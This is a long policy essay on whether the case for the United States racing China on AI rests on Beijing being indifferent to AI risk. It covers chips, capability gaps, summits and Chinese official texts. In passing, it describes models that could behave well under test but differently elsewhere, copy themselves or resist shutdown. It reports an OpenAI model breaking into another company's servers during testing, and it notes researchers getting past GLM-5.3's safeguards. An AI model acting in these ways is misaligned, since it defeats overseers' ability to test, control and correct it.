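# How far arguments for racing China on AI depend on believing Beijing indifferent to AI risk

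## The race with China and the fear of catastrophe

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many American officials, AI companies and analysts argue that the United States must stay ahead, and many of them also think the technology may be catastrophically dangerous. They are arguing for racing, which means developing advanced AI faster than would be wise if safety were the only concern, in order to stay ahead of a rival. The main alternative is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

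### Frontier AI and the dangers people see in it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time. In December 2026, the frontier models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its close rivals from OpenAI and Google. All three companies are American. To make such a model, a company runs vast amounts of text, code and images through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the network predicts the material well. Further training on tasks such as programming then enables the network to do useful work, often for hours without human intervention.

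A closed model stays on the company's own servers, so the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and strip out its safeguards. The best American models are closed, while the best open-weight models are Chinese. This affects both the danger the models pose and any attempt to measure the gap between the two countries.

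Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. One possible cause is misuse, where people use a capable system to do great harm, and the evidence for this is most developed for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which also had strong cyberattack abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they report in the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same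 techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its verdict deserves some caution, but outsiders have found much the same level of skill. One report in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running collection of its work on downloadable models, describes how GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser attacks fall far short of mass death, but the catastrophic fear is that help with biological weapons, or with attacks on power and water systems, will spread in the same way and about as fast.

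Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. It can happen without a malicious user. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that looks right during training, and the result may be a system that behaves well under test and differently elsewhere. If such a system could hide the difference, copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown, its makers might find the mistake too late to correct it. How likely this is remains one of the most disputed questions in the field.

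Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI, strengthens both the fear of catastrophe and the urge to race. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, treats it as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, while the full version, in which models build their successors with no human involved, is not yet possible but may be close. If full self-improvement arrives suddenly, it could give the leader a decisive advantage, which may persuade some readers to hurry, but it could also leave very little time to notice that something had gone wrong, which may persuade others to slow down.

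### Chips and export controls

Building a frontier model takes ideas, data and computing power. Ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Anyone willing to collect data can get it, and a company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. Computing power is harder to get because it depends on chips that very few firms can make. Nvidia, the leading designer, is American, and its most advanced chips are made in Taiwan using machines that only a handful of companies in allied countries produce. The obvious way for a government to hold back another country's AI is therefore to restrict its access to computing power.

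Export controls are American and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington began imposing them in their present form in 2022 and has tightened and loosened them several times since. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he judged "probably many years behind".

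The controls have had two large gaps. Smugglers move chips into China through third countries, and Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres abroad, which was legal for a long time. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

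How much strict export controls widen the American lead depends a good deal on how well China can make its own chips. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, whether at home or rented, under two American policies. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls by 2030 to five times, or to three if China succeeds in expanding its chip production. If Washington enforces the controls strictly and revokes the H200 licences, the advantage in 2027 doubles from six times to twelve. By 2030 it reaches seventeen times if Chinese production disappoints, but drops to five if production goes well. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

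### How far apart the two countries are

America's sixfold advantage in computing power has not produced anything like a sixfold advantage in its models. The difference is usually expressed as a lead, the number of months by which the best American systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They serve as estimates of the American lead only because the best open-weight models happen to be Chinese and the best closed ones American.

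The most recent estimate comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index that combines many tests of general ability into a single score that is comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

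The 93-day lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, as it will until a better open-weight model appears. Customers could already use Kimi over the internet from 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from that date reduces the lag at release to 52 days. Willison also reported that on a different index from the same testing company, Kimi scored above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The method measures how long ago the American frontier was at Kimi's current level, not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368.

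Epoch AI's figures for general ability are close to Raschka's. It put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. It likened the gap in scores to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Users would notice that difference, but it hardly amounts to a different class of technology.

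The American lead looks longer in cyberattack. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied Epoch AI's method to tests of hacking skill alone. It found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran its own evaluations on slightly older Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 also points to a gap of about five months, but this is a cruder measure. It is the time between Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had one dangerous skill and its finding that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong skills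 of the same kind. It does not establish whether GLM-5.3 was quite as good as Mythos Preview.

In late 2026, the American lead seems to be about three months in general ability and perhaps twice that in cyberattack. These estimates exclude models that companies haven't released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lead is larger if American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if Chinese companies hold theirs back longer. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can tell which is the case.

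### September to December 2026

Washington and Beijing were already talking about AI before the autumn. When President Trump visited China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

What changed in September was that the heads of American AI companies began asking for slower progress themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of pacing, and by the middle of the month experts at a Washington think tank were assessing new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, in Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A companion piece, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026),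 observed that worry about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The objection that everyone had to deal with was China. A podcast from another think tank carried it in the title, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

Xi came to Washington on 24 September for a three-day summit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reported Xi as saying that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. According to the Chinese government's account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The summit produced a channel for handling AI-related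 incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that their one substantive agreement was that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

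Bessent also said the administration would not ease off because American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. In remarks that AsiaOne carried, he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. Officials who take this view expect that slowing down would leave America more exposed. Amodei instead proposes slowing both countries, with tighter export controls holding China back while American companies pace themselves. Neither summit limited how fast either country develops AI or how capable its systems may become. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

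Xi's public language about safety risks and human control this autumn was closer to that of the Americans who want to slow down than Trump's was. Leaders can say such things at a summit without committing to anything, and Xi may mean much less by them than those Americans do. But people who argue for racing often assume that China would press ahead whatever the danger, and it is seldom clear how much of their case would hold if Beijing feared catastrophe as much as the American critics of racing do.

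## What "indifferent to AI risk" can mean

Americans who say that Beijing does not care about AI risk may mean any of four things:

- Belief: Chinese leaders do not think catastrophic AI risk is real.
- Priority: Chinese leaders think the risk is real but rank it below economic growth, national power or the Communist Party's hold on office.
- Practice: Chinese AI developers do not act on the risk, whatever their leaders think.
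- Response to offers: Beijing would not restrain its AI development whatever the United States offered in return.

Any of these four can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the rest. They are easy to confuse because all four seem to imply that China will press ahead.

### How the four claims come apart

Chinese leaders could be indifferent to AI risk only in the sense that they do not believe in it. Suppose they regarded loss of control as science fiction. Engineers at Chinese companies might disagree and test their models carefully anyway, and the leaders might still be glad to sign a mutual limit on AI development because it would stop the Americans from pulling further ahead.

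If Beijing is indifferent only in priority, its leaders fear a catastrophe but care more about growth, so they will not slow down alone. Companies might still be careful to protect their reputations, and the government might still accept a limit if Washington offered enough in return, such as access to better chips. No single person can be indifferent in both belief and priority, because a person must think a danger exists to rank it low, but a government can be if its members disagree.

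Chinese AI companies can act in ways that don't reflect the leadership's views. Leaders might believe AI is dangerous, make that danger their top priority and want a treaty, while a start-up short of money publishes a model that nobody has tested for dangerous skills. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the general point that the party-state constrains Chinese companies, but Beijing's bureaucrats do not fully control them.

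Finally, leaders might fear the danger, put safety first and police their companies strictly, yet refuse every limit because they trust only themselves to build the technology safely. Many Americans who argue for racing trust only their own country in this way, and few people would call them indifferent.

### Ignorance, incapacity and distrust

A government can also fail to act on a danger for reasons other than indifference, such as never having taken in the argument. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wrote during September's alarm about extinction that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". His advice makes sense if Chinese leaders are not yet scared and evidence could scare them. It would have little effect on leaders who had heard the argument and rejected it, or who were already scared but cared more about something else.

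A government may also care about AI risk but lack the means to reduce it. Inspectors may not know how to test for a dangerous ability, or may have no way to recall a model once people have downloaded it. Scarce chips make this worse, since a company with few chips gives up more when it uses them for safety tests. Chinese writers openly acknowledge the shortage. For example, Yang Jianlei (2026) conceded in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a party journal, that China still depended on others for high-end training chips.

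Distrust is the hardest of these to tell from indifference, because both can lead a government to refuse a proposal. A government that wanted to slow down might refuse because it expected the other side to cheat, or because it thought the proposal was a trick to preserve an American lead. The right offer could change its mind, whereas a government indifferent in its response to offers would refuse that one too.

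American policy should depend on which of these problems Washington faces. If Beijing doesn't understand the risks, evidence may help, and if it lacks the ability to address them, technical help may. If the problem is distrust, the two sides need ways to check that each keeps its word. If Beijing would refuse every offer, none of this would help, and the argument for relying on a lead would be much stronger.

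### Which dangers Chinese officials have in mind

When Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction drew attention in China in September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for "some of the same risks". The word "some" is important because Chinese officials can mean several quite different dangers when they talk about AI risk.

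One of the most detailed statements on AI risk is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry handles counter-intelligence and foreign espionage. He published it on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a journal run by the national internet regulator. Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the six risks he described.

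Chen began with political security. Hostile forces, he wrote, could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply, which would threaten China's political system and its ideology. He went on to cyberattack, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking was turning into an automated industry and endangering China's critical infrastructure. His other four risks were:

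- espionage and data leaks, including through foreign AI products
- foreign monopoly over key technology
- strain on China's laws and social order
- the use of AI in war

The list does not include loss of control. Chen came closest when he wrote that opaque algorithms and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, an ordinary problem for regulators.

Yet Chen's list covers more than threats to the regime. It includes attacks on critical infrastructure, a potentially catastrophic misuse of AI that he plainly takes seriously. But he associates this danger with American models, which gives him a reason to want stronger Chinese ones.

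Chen's silence on loss of control is weak evidence about what the wider leadership believes. His ministry exists to protect the Party and the state from their enemies, and an AI system that escapes its makers' control without anyone intending it falls outside that job.

Two months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, dealt directly with loss of control. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast self-improvement, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The essay presented this as more alarming than the deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons it had already discussed.

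The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so a warning there carries more weight than one in a newspaper column or an academic paper. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his remark and adds two cautions. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

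Sheehan's judgement is about how unusual it was for those words to appear in that journal. It doesn't show how many leaders share the fear, and the byline is little help, since Qing Yuan gives no office or affiliation. The editors do seem to have meant the passage, however. On 27 November the journal's website, Qiushi Online, reran the essay's account of the dangers, with the warning about survival intact, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

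Other writers in the Chinese political press have taken different views. In June, Yang described panic about machines replacing humans as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes, because AI is, in Yang's view, a tool of production with no consciousness or moral judgement of its own. Yang knew of the fear and rejected it, which makes this disbelief rather than ignorance. Yang's reasoning is a weak answer to the worry about loss of control, because a system can pursue an aim its makers did not intend without being conscious.

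In August, Tang Shiqi (2026), dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, asked in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* whether humans could avoid surrendering their place as masters of the world to something cleverer than they are. He thought AI still lacked intuition and moral feeling, but left open whether it always would.

A government document is probably stronger evidence than any of these essays. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that an AI safety framework released by Beijing contains a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. This is close to the American worry about recursive self-improvement, so the idea has at least reached the people who draft official guidance.

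### Where safety ranks

Believing in a danger requires no sacrifice until the belief conflicts with another goal. Chen's essay summarizes Xi's policy on weighing innovation against security. The policy treats innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement" (Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, an English translation).

Calling Beijing indifferent to AI risk may simply mean that it puts development ahead of safety. It may also mean that Beijing lets development go as fast as possible, provided safety never falls below a minimum standard. In that case, how indifferent Beijing is depends on how high the standard is and what Beijing would give up to maintain it.

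The AI law China is now preparing may be the best opportunity to find out. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and would set safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The justice minister had promised at the annual session of parliament earlier in the year to speed up research on one.

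Wang is a deputy head of one department, well below the level of a minister. But he was setting out his agency's plans for the five-year period that began in 2026, and such plans give officials work to do, which an essay need not. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou, 2026), Wang said the government would push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try products with more room for error.

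The harms Wang described in most detail were lost jobs, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots. None is catastrophic in the relevant sense. But he also mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world this year, and Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reported that he said no single company, industry or country could solve the problem alone.

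Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) connected Wang's announcement with OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into another company's servers during testing. Phoenix made that connection itself and quoted nothing from Wang about models escaping control. A law that followed his list closely would deal mainly with harms to workers and consumers.

Even the *Qiushi* essay ends with mild proposals. Qing Yuan wanted warning systems, firm red lines and AI that always remains under human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and did not call for a slowdown. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, which are odd starting points if the danger is human extinction.

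One explanation is that safety ranks below development. Qing Yuan's essay offers another, distrust, and blames repeated unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the great powers and holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chen made a similar complaint when he counted foreign monopoly among his six risks. The complaint is convenient for a country under export controls, but it could be true, and both explanations could hold at once.

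Neither the fear nor the competing aims are entirely new. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Two years later, the fear is more explicit and the competing aims remain.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Sceptics think these words should count for little. In a thread that the user DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had spent almost a decade in China dismissed Chinese talk of safe AI as "sour grapes" from a country that was nowhere near deploying anything significant. The commenter argued that restraint is "completely costless" for those with nothing to restrain, and that it makes their leaders look wise. Another participant cited Xi's talk of humanity's common destiny as a reason to think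 China might be the better steward of global safety, but this is the kind of evidence the sceptic distrusts.

The *Qiushi* essay gives the sceptics more evidence. It warns about human survival, but it also argues against export controls and supports a larger role for the United Nations and a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. China would want all of this even if AI were perfectly safe. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when a show of concern was useful.

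The sceptical commenter predicted that if China were closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, its leaders would drop the talk of restraint and promise to lead the world into a prosperous future. Chinese models are now only months behind, but the warnings in the party press have become sharper. The prediction has not held up well, though this does not refute the sceptic, since China is still behind and short of chips.

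Beijing's warnings also don't look much like a ploy to make America slow down. If they were, Beijing should have welcomed the September calls from American company heads for slower progress, but it dismissed them, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The dismissal gives little reason to think Beijing would act on its fear, though.

More generally, internal party texts and binding rules are harder for sceptics to dismiss than speeches to foreigners. When leaders tell their own officials that something is dangerous, those officials may act on it in ways that hurt companies and slow growth. The essays by Chen and Qing Yuan were public, but both appeared in Chinese in official journals. The editors of *Qiushi* are unlikely to have printed a claim about human extinction twice if they thought the leadership found it absurd.

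Chen's text is the most likely to be sincere, because he was telling Chinese officials what to guard against and accusing foreigners throughout, which was unlikely to win foreigners over. But the dangers he described were subversion, espionage and cyberattack. Qing Yuan wrote about loss of control, and did so in an essay on global governance, where diplomacy is a more natural explanation for raising the subject.

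Binding rules would be better evidence that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, because companies have to spend money obeying them. So far, China has mostly promised rules on loss of control rather than enacted them. Sceptics of Beijing's concern would struggle to explain away a law that required developers to test whether a model could escape supervision, or that let regulators halt a dangerous training run. If the law covers only deepfakes and job losses, it will support their doubts.

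### What remains of each claim

If "indifferent" means that Beijing doesn't believe AI is dangerous, the claim is hard to defend in any sweeping form. The minister of state security has described catastrophic misuse as a present danger. The evidence of belief in loss of control is thinner, and consists mainly of an essay by a writer of unknown rank, a passage in a government framework and Xi's repeated phrase about human control. These sources show that the idea has official standing in Beijing, but not how strongly Xi or anyone around him believes it. Disbelief may also be more common in Chinese AI companies than in the government. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese developers increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but not far exceed them, and the worst fears about loss of control are mostly about systems that far exceed them.

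The claim about priority fits the record best. No Chinese official in these statements commits the country to giving up any AI capability to reduce catastrophic risk, and Beijing's summary of its own policy puts innovation first. But much the same is true of Washington, where Trump resists curbs and Bessent has refused to ease off. Since both governments share this ranking, it is not by itself a reason to want one ahead of the other.

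Official statements provide very little evidence of what happens in practice. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and a leadership worried about AI speeding up its own development might be expected to object. Whether Chinese companies are more careless than American ones depends on how they test and release their models.

Of the four claims, the one about how Beijing responds to offers matters most to anyone deciding whether to race, and it has the least evidence. In May, Singer (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier American and Chinese dialogues on AI had failed, but thought a new one could be different. Beijing has since agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither requires it to show restraint. In September it rejected calls for restraint from company heads, who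 could not promise American restraint in return. Only Washington could, and the Trump administration has not offered to slow down if China does.

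## The case for racing, premise by premise

People who argue for racing seldom set out every step. An official usually states one or two premises, such as that AI will decide who holds power or that China will not wait, and leaves the audience to fill in the rest. In full, the case has seven premises:

- Premise 1: Advanced AI gives very great power to whoever leads in it.
- Premise 2: China can build advanced AI, and will do so if the United States slows down.
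- Premise 3a (the carelessness premise): A Chinese-led project would run more catastrophic risk than an American-led one.
- Premise 3b (the authoritarian-control premise): A Chinese lead would be bad even if the AI were safe, because of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with it.
- Premise 4: If the United States slowed down, China would not slow down in return.
- Premise 5: Racing makes an American lead much more likely.
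- Premise 6: The catastrophic risk that racing adds is smaller than what racing gains.

Premises 3a and 3b share a number because either is enough to make a Chinese lead frightening. Someone who rejected both might still want American companies to win, as they might want Boeing to outsell Airbus, but would be unlikely to risk catastrophe for it.

Premises 2 and 4 sound alike, but premise 2 can be true when premise 4 is false. If China responded to an American slowdown by halving its own speed, for example, it would still build advanced AI eventually. Premise 4 rules out a joint slowdown by both countries, which may be the least burdensome way to prevent a Chinese lead.

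### Three conclusions that people run together

"Stay ahead of China" can stand for three different policies:

1. The United States should not stop developing advanced AI on its own.
2. The United States should keep its lead by denying China advanced chips.
3. The United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

Refusing to stop unilaterally is the easiest position to defend. A country that stops while its rival continues will eventually lose its lead, so premise 5 is almost trivially true here. Defending premise 6 only requires comparing a complete halt with continuing at a careful pace.

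Denying China chips holds it back, and Washington can do this however fast American companies choose to move. The argument for doing so does not need premise 4, and premise 6 is much easier to satisfy because denying chips does not make American systems more dangerous. The argument does need a premise that is not on the list, that export controls widen the American lead. In Rhodium Group's projections, whether they do depends largely on how well China can make its own chips.

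The case for going as fast as possible requires premises 1, 2 and 4, at least one of 3a and 3b, and a demanding version of premises 5 and 6. Going faster than a careful pace must add enough lead to justify the extra risk, and it is not enough that continuing is better than stopping.

A policy can fall well short of that third one and still count as racing. Anyone who would stop for safety reasons but continues because of China is already racing to some degree.

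People can hold one of these conclusions and reject another. Testifying at a House committee hearing in June 2025, Mark Beall (2025) promised that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily. He also said that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with Beijing might be possible if each side could verify what the other was doing. Beall wanted to win the race in ordinary commercial and military AI, and to find a way out of the race to build systems far more capable than people.

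### The official argument for speed

The Trump administration's public case took shape in September 2026. Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, and the next day a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that some regulation was needed, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

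Trump's answer contains premise 1 in its strongest form, since it treats AI as a contest with one winner. It also settles premise 6, because racing adds no catastrophic risk if the catastrophes are imaginary. The answer includes no claim about how carefully Chinese companies work, and Trump could not consistently add that they are careless, because that premise assumes the danger is real.

Bessent does seem to think it is real, and he has also made the strongest statements about the stakes. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The fuller wording in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) is a little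 narrower. He was describing what would happen if China were to "pull away" from the United States, which suggests a large and growing lead rather than a model that is better for a month or two.

Bessent has combined this with talks. A week after that warning, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). He had already told an interviewer in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By November he was describing a dialogue about model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*).

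Bessent therefore argues for staying ahead of a government he thinks is worth talking to about safety. His November remark about "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks comes closer to the premise that Beijing is careless about AI risk, but his main argument is about the power a Chinese lead would bring.

House Speaker Mike Johnson objects more narrowly, to government restrictions on AI. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports him saying that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its edge, with serious consequences for national security. Yet he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", and he supported independent auditors and more transparency (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium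 on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

Johnson's argument counts against a halt imposed by law, but it falls well short of a case for going as fast as possible. It is also slightly odd, because a slowdown that companies choose would shrink the US lead as much as one that Congress orders. If any slowdown would let China overtake the US, Johnson should oppose both.

Trump supplied premise 4 on 24 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington. Asked about AI, he said he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, so Trump's account of the Chinese position was at best incomplete. But it shows that someone can expect China not to slow down without accusing it of recklessness, since Trump described both governments as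 making the same choice.

Democrats make parts of the case too. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a committee a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He said the army was a form of artificial general intelligence, and that China was making "an all-out push to dominate" that technology (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He appealed to fear of both the technology and China's progress (premise 2), as many American politicians now do.

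### A national security project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much more detailed case two years earlier. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that AI could match human researchers within a few years and then automate its own improvement, and that the first country to get there would gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the American government to be running the work in some form by 2027 or 2028, as it had run the Manhattan Project.

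Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by stealing secrets from badly guarded American laboratories and building power stations faster than America could. He feared what a dictator would do with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also took loss of control seriously, which gave him another reason to want a large lead. A country two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage, while one with a larger lead could use some of that time to work on safety.

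His case relies heavily on premises 1, 2 and 3b. It would still hold if Chinese leaders turned out to be terrified of superintelligence, because they might then be even keener to control it themselves.

### The entente strategy

An entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to secure a clear advantage in AI, deny rivals the means to catch up, and later offer them terms. Dario Amodei popularised the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from a paper that RAND, an American research institute, was then preparing.

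In Amodei's version, the democracies would secure their supply chains, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with a growing group of countries that supported the coalition. The coalition's remaining opponents would eventually find it better to accept terms than to hold out. The physicist Max Tegmark soon objected that the winners might not be able to control the AI they had built.

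*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) called on the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its four authors had influence in Washington. They included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who was running RAND at the time.

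The strategy depends on a very high estimate of what AI will be able to do. In a newspaper article, Amodei and a co-author (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science. It would do work that takes people months or years, such as designing new weapons. A data centre could run a vast number of such systems at once, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses". If that is roughly right, a government that has one when its rivals do not has gained something like an ally with an enormous scientific establishment. They called for strong export controls and "proactive development efforts" to turn this into an advantage for the free world.

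Amodei's colleagues have given reasons why it matters which country is ahead. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told the June 2025 hearing that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it personally wanted. A later Anthropic paper setting out two scenarios for 2028 identifies the Chinese Communist Party as the regime best able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule. Both are versions of the authoritarian-control premise. Clark takes care not to rest his version on anyone's attitudes, since in his view even kind and cautious Chinese engineers would produce an authoritarian system.

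The most detailed argument for denying China chips comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most important factor that America could control. By his figures, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. China had the advantage in electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

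Those figures support premise 2, because a country with that much power and engineering talent can build advanced AI if it gets the chips. They also explain why Chhabra wanted Washington to refuse to sell even second-tier chips such as the H200. He cites the Party's ambition to dominate key technologies and the power AI will bring, not the safety record of Chinese companies. Anthropic would gain from the controls it recommends, which is a reason to check the figures but does not make the reasoning wrong.

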